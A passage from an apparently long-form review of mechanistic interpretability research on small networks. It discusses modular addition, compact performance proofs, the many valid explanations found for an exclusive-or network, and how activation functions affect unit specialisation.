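Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong's group had trained, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and examined the sums these units receive. In both networks the sums formed the same flat disc, which was supposed to identify a Pizza. Across 703 trained networks, the units in the two designs also peaked at nearly the same places on the grid of pairs.

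I don't think this settles the question, because the comparison concerns the hidden layer's inputs, and the difference Zhong's group measured was mostly in the network's outputs.

In the Clock, the score of the right answer barely depended on how far apart the two numbers were, while in the Pizza it depended almost entirely on that distance. Whether the networks share an algorithm therefore depends on which layer one compares. Both groups could run the networks on every pair of numbers, and they never disagreed about the recorded activations.

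In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a description broad enough to cover all these networks. They argue that a hidden unit switches on for a group of numbers that are close together on its own circle, and they call such a group an approximate coset. An exact coset is, for example, all the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6.

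Their example shows how much a selectivity score depends on the category. With 66 numbers, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, because 66 is 6 × 11. Multiples of 6 all give 1 and the next highest value is 0.5, so the wave has a selectivity score of 0.5 for "multiple of 6". With 67 numbers, which is prime, a wave of the same frequency does not repeat exactly within the range. Its highest value is still 1, but the next is 0.996, and no natural category has a gap worth reporting. The two waves look similar and serve much the same purpose. A researcher who tested only for particular numbers or answers would have missed the gap in the first wave too.

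### Running every input as a proof

When a task has a finite list of inputs, running the network on all of them proves its accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked how much shorter than this a proof could be if one understood the network.

One study trained 151 small transformers, which had attention but no layer of hidden units, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It tested each transformer on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. The average accuracy was 99.92%, or about 13,000 wrong answers per transformer.

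Each extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64. At a million lists per second, testing every list of four takes 17 seconds, every list of six takes 19 hours, and every list of eight takes almost nine years. The group chose lists of four because they were the longest it could practically test in full.

The networks solved the task by copying the numbers they attended to. The attention weight grew about 3.4 times with each step up in size, so the largest number dominated. The output is essentially a weighted average of what the network copies from each position, plus a part that depends on the last number. A mixture of two distractors therefore can't do more harm than the worse of them alone. In the list 10, 40, 25, 7, for example, the distractors are 10 and 25. If the network answers 40 whenever the list contains only 40, 7 and one of these distractors, it must also answer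 40 for the mixed list. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers.

Shorter proofs treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst for each:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound some parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
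| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last two rows addresses a problem with using interval arithmetic on deeper layers, where the worst cases of two parts can't occur together because both depend on the same number. With its "mean+diff trick", the group moves most of the dependence on that number into one part before looking for the lowest value.

All four rows describe the same networks, so the lower figures reflect what the proof could not rule out. Small irregularities were the main obstacle. When the group simplified several weight matrices and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error far exceeded the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

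A guarantee that a network is correct on 95% of inputs is useful, but a similar guarantee for a hidden unit would not establish that the unit is selective, because the other 5% of inputs could include an exception.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, go further and say that evaluating a hidden layer on every input gives "zero understanding" of how it works. They found that the hidden units in Pizza networks perform numerical integration. For a given frequency, each unit contributes a thin rectangle, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the area under a curve. That area is ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), where k here is the angle between neighbouring numbers, and it is the score the network has to compute. The error is smaller when the units' phases are more evenly spread, and the group could bound it from the weights without running the network on every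 pair of inputs.

Complete recordings seem to provide more than "zero understanding", since Nanda's group found the waves partly by plotting units over the whole grid. But a list of 12,769 correct answers doesn't show how the network computes them.

Short proofs can also help to choose between explanations. Two earlier groups had disagreed about how networks learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a set of objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, turned the explanations into proofs. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. Their own new explanation led to a proof that was three times faster than running every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of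 networks, the new explanation may be incomplete, or the proof may have underestimated their accuracy.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of exclusive-or

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) went back to exclusive-or using a network with two hidden layers of three units each, slightly larger than the one from 1986. They asked how many explanations would pass the tests researchers normally use.

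They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. Then they tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543.

One invented unit is enough to show where the ambiguity comes from:

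| Input | Activation | Read as "or" | Read as "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.1 | no | no |
| 01 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 10 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 11 | 0.9 | yes | yes |

The unit computes "or" with a threshold of 0.3 but "and" with a threshold of 0.7. Its selectivity score is 0.4 in both cases, and the task has no other inputs that could be used to decide between the two.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula and searching the network for it. Exclusive-or can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These formulas give the same answers but use different intermediate steps. To test whether some units carry a given step, researchers replace their activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. The group tried two formulas and found 159 ways to place them in the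 network that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

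The totals depend on the counting method. Counting two circuits separately when they differ by one idle connection inflates the totals, while searching for labels only in single units lowers them, because it ignores steps spread over several units. Whatever the totals, the more troubling result is that two different algorithms passed a test that intervenes in the network, on every possible input.

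Méloux and colleagues make the case that an explanation need not be unique. It may be good enough for its purpose if it predicts what the network does and lets people change the network in predictable ways. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If uniqueness does matter, the researchers suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

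The ambiguity is mostly harmless for claims about selectivity, since the unit in the table separates "or" from its opposite and also separates "and" from its opposite. These claims conflict only when someone adds that the network uses the unit for one of these purposes. Recordings of the unit can't establish that, as the removals in the word network showed.

Later work has mostly accepted that more than one explanation can fit, and has looked for ways to work despite this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, instead of only the one a method returns. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an explanation without identifying it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines what happens outside research, where the stakes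 are higher, when a company files an explanation with a regulator, and how much that explanation changes with reasonable choices in the analysis.

### When units specialise, and what their weights show

Berkeley's value units formed clean bands and Vankov and Bowers's sigmoids mostly did not, but these results did not show how much the activation function matters. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares activation functions directly, in networks with 256 hidden units that learned 11 simple tasks, such as pointing towards a stimulus or away from it. For two of the tasks, a unit counted as specialised if its activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. With softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU, 74% of the units were specialised. With tanh, a sigmoid-like S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, 30% were.

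This measure is much looser than a selectivity score, since a specialised unit can still respond in both tasks. The inputs also contained random noise, so nobody could have listed them all. But the comparison supports the suspicion that some older disagreements about local codes were partly about activation functions.

Pressure to use few connections seems to matter too. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), a network with three layers of 300 ReLUs learned to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two numbers, with training that favoured sparse connections. Weights in the early layers tended to serve several calculations, while more of those in the deeper layers served only one. This finding concerns connections, and a unit whose connections serve one calculation need not be selective for any category of input.

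Other researchers study a network's weights instead of recording its activations. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, look at which weights are positive and which are negative in networks that compute logical expressions. These signs can show what a unit helps to compute when its activations don't. Suppose a ReLU has weights of 1 on four binary inputs, A, B, C and D, and a bias of −1, and helps to detect both "A and B" and "C and D". It also switches on for A and C, so it isn't selective for either pair. But if A and B have positive weights into the same set of units, and C and D into a different set that overlaps with it, the pattern of signs across the layer reveals both pairs. So far, researchers have applied the method mainly to logical expressions.

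*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a network that cannot be understood by looking for a few important connections, because training produced a dense circuit, which spreads the work over many connections. The network's task, which *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls the universal AND, is to compute for every pair of inputs whether both are on. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs. If at most two inputs can be on at once, the task allows only 5,051 patterns, although the input layer could accept 2^100. The paper presents the dense circuit as a further reason why hidden units rarely stand for one thing, and states that it does not explain why training produced these particular weights.

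Some of these mechanisms may also exist in large models. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months and days of the week. Nobody can check such a model on every input, so the evidence comes from a sample of inputs, as it does for AlexNet.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that researchers moved on to large models before putting enough work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, and that the field is not close to fully understanding them. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks trained on algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and biases). According to 4o4-ai's summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The exclusive-or network with 45,543 labelled circuits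 would have 25 parameters.
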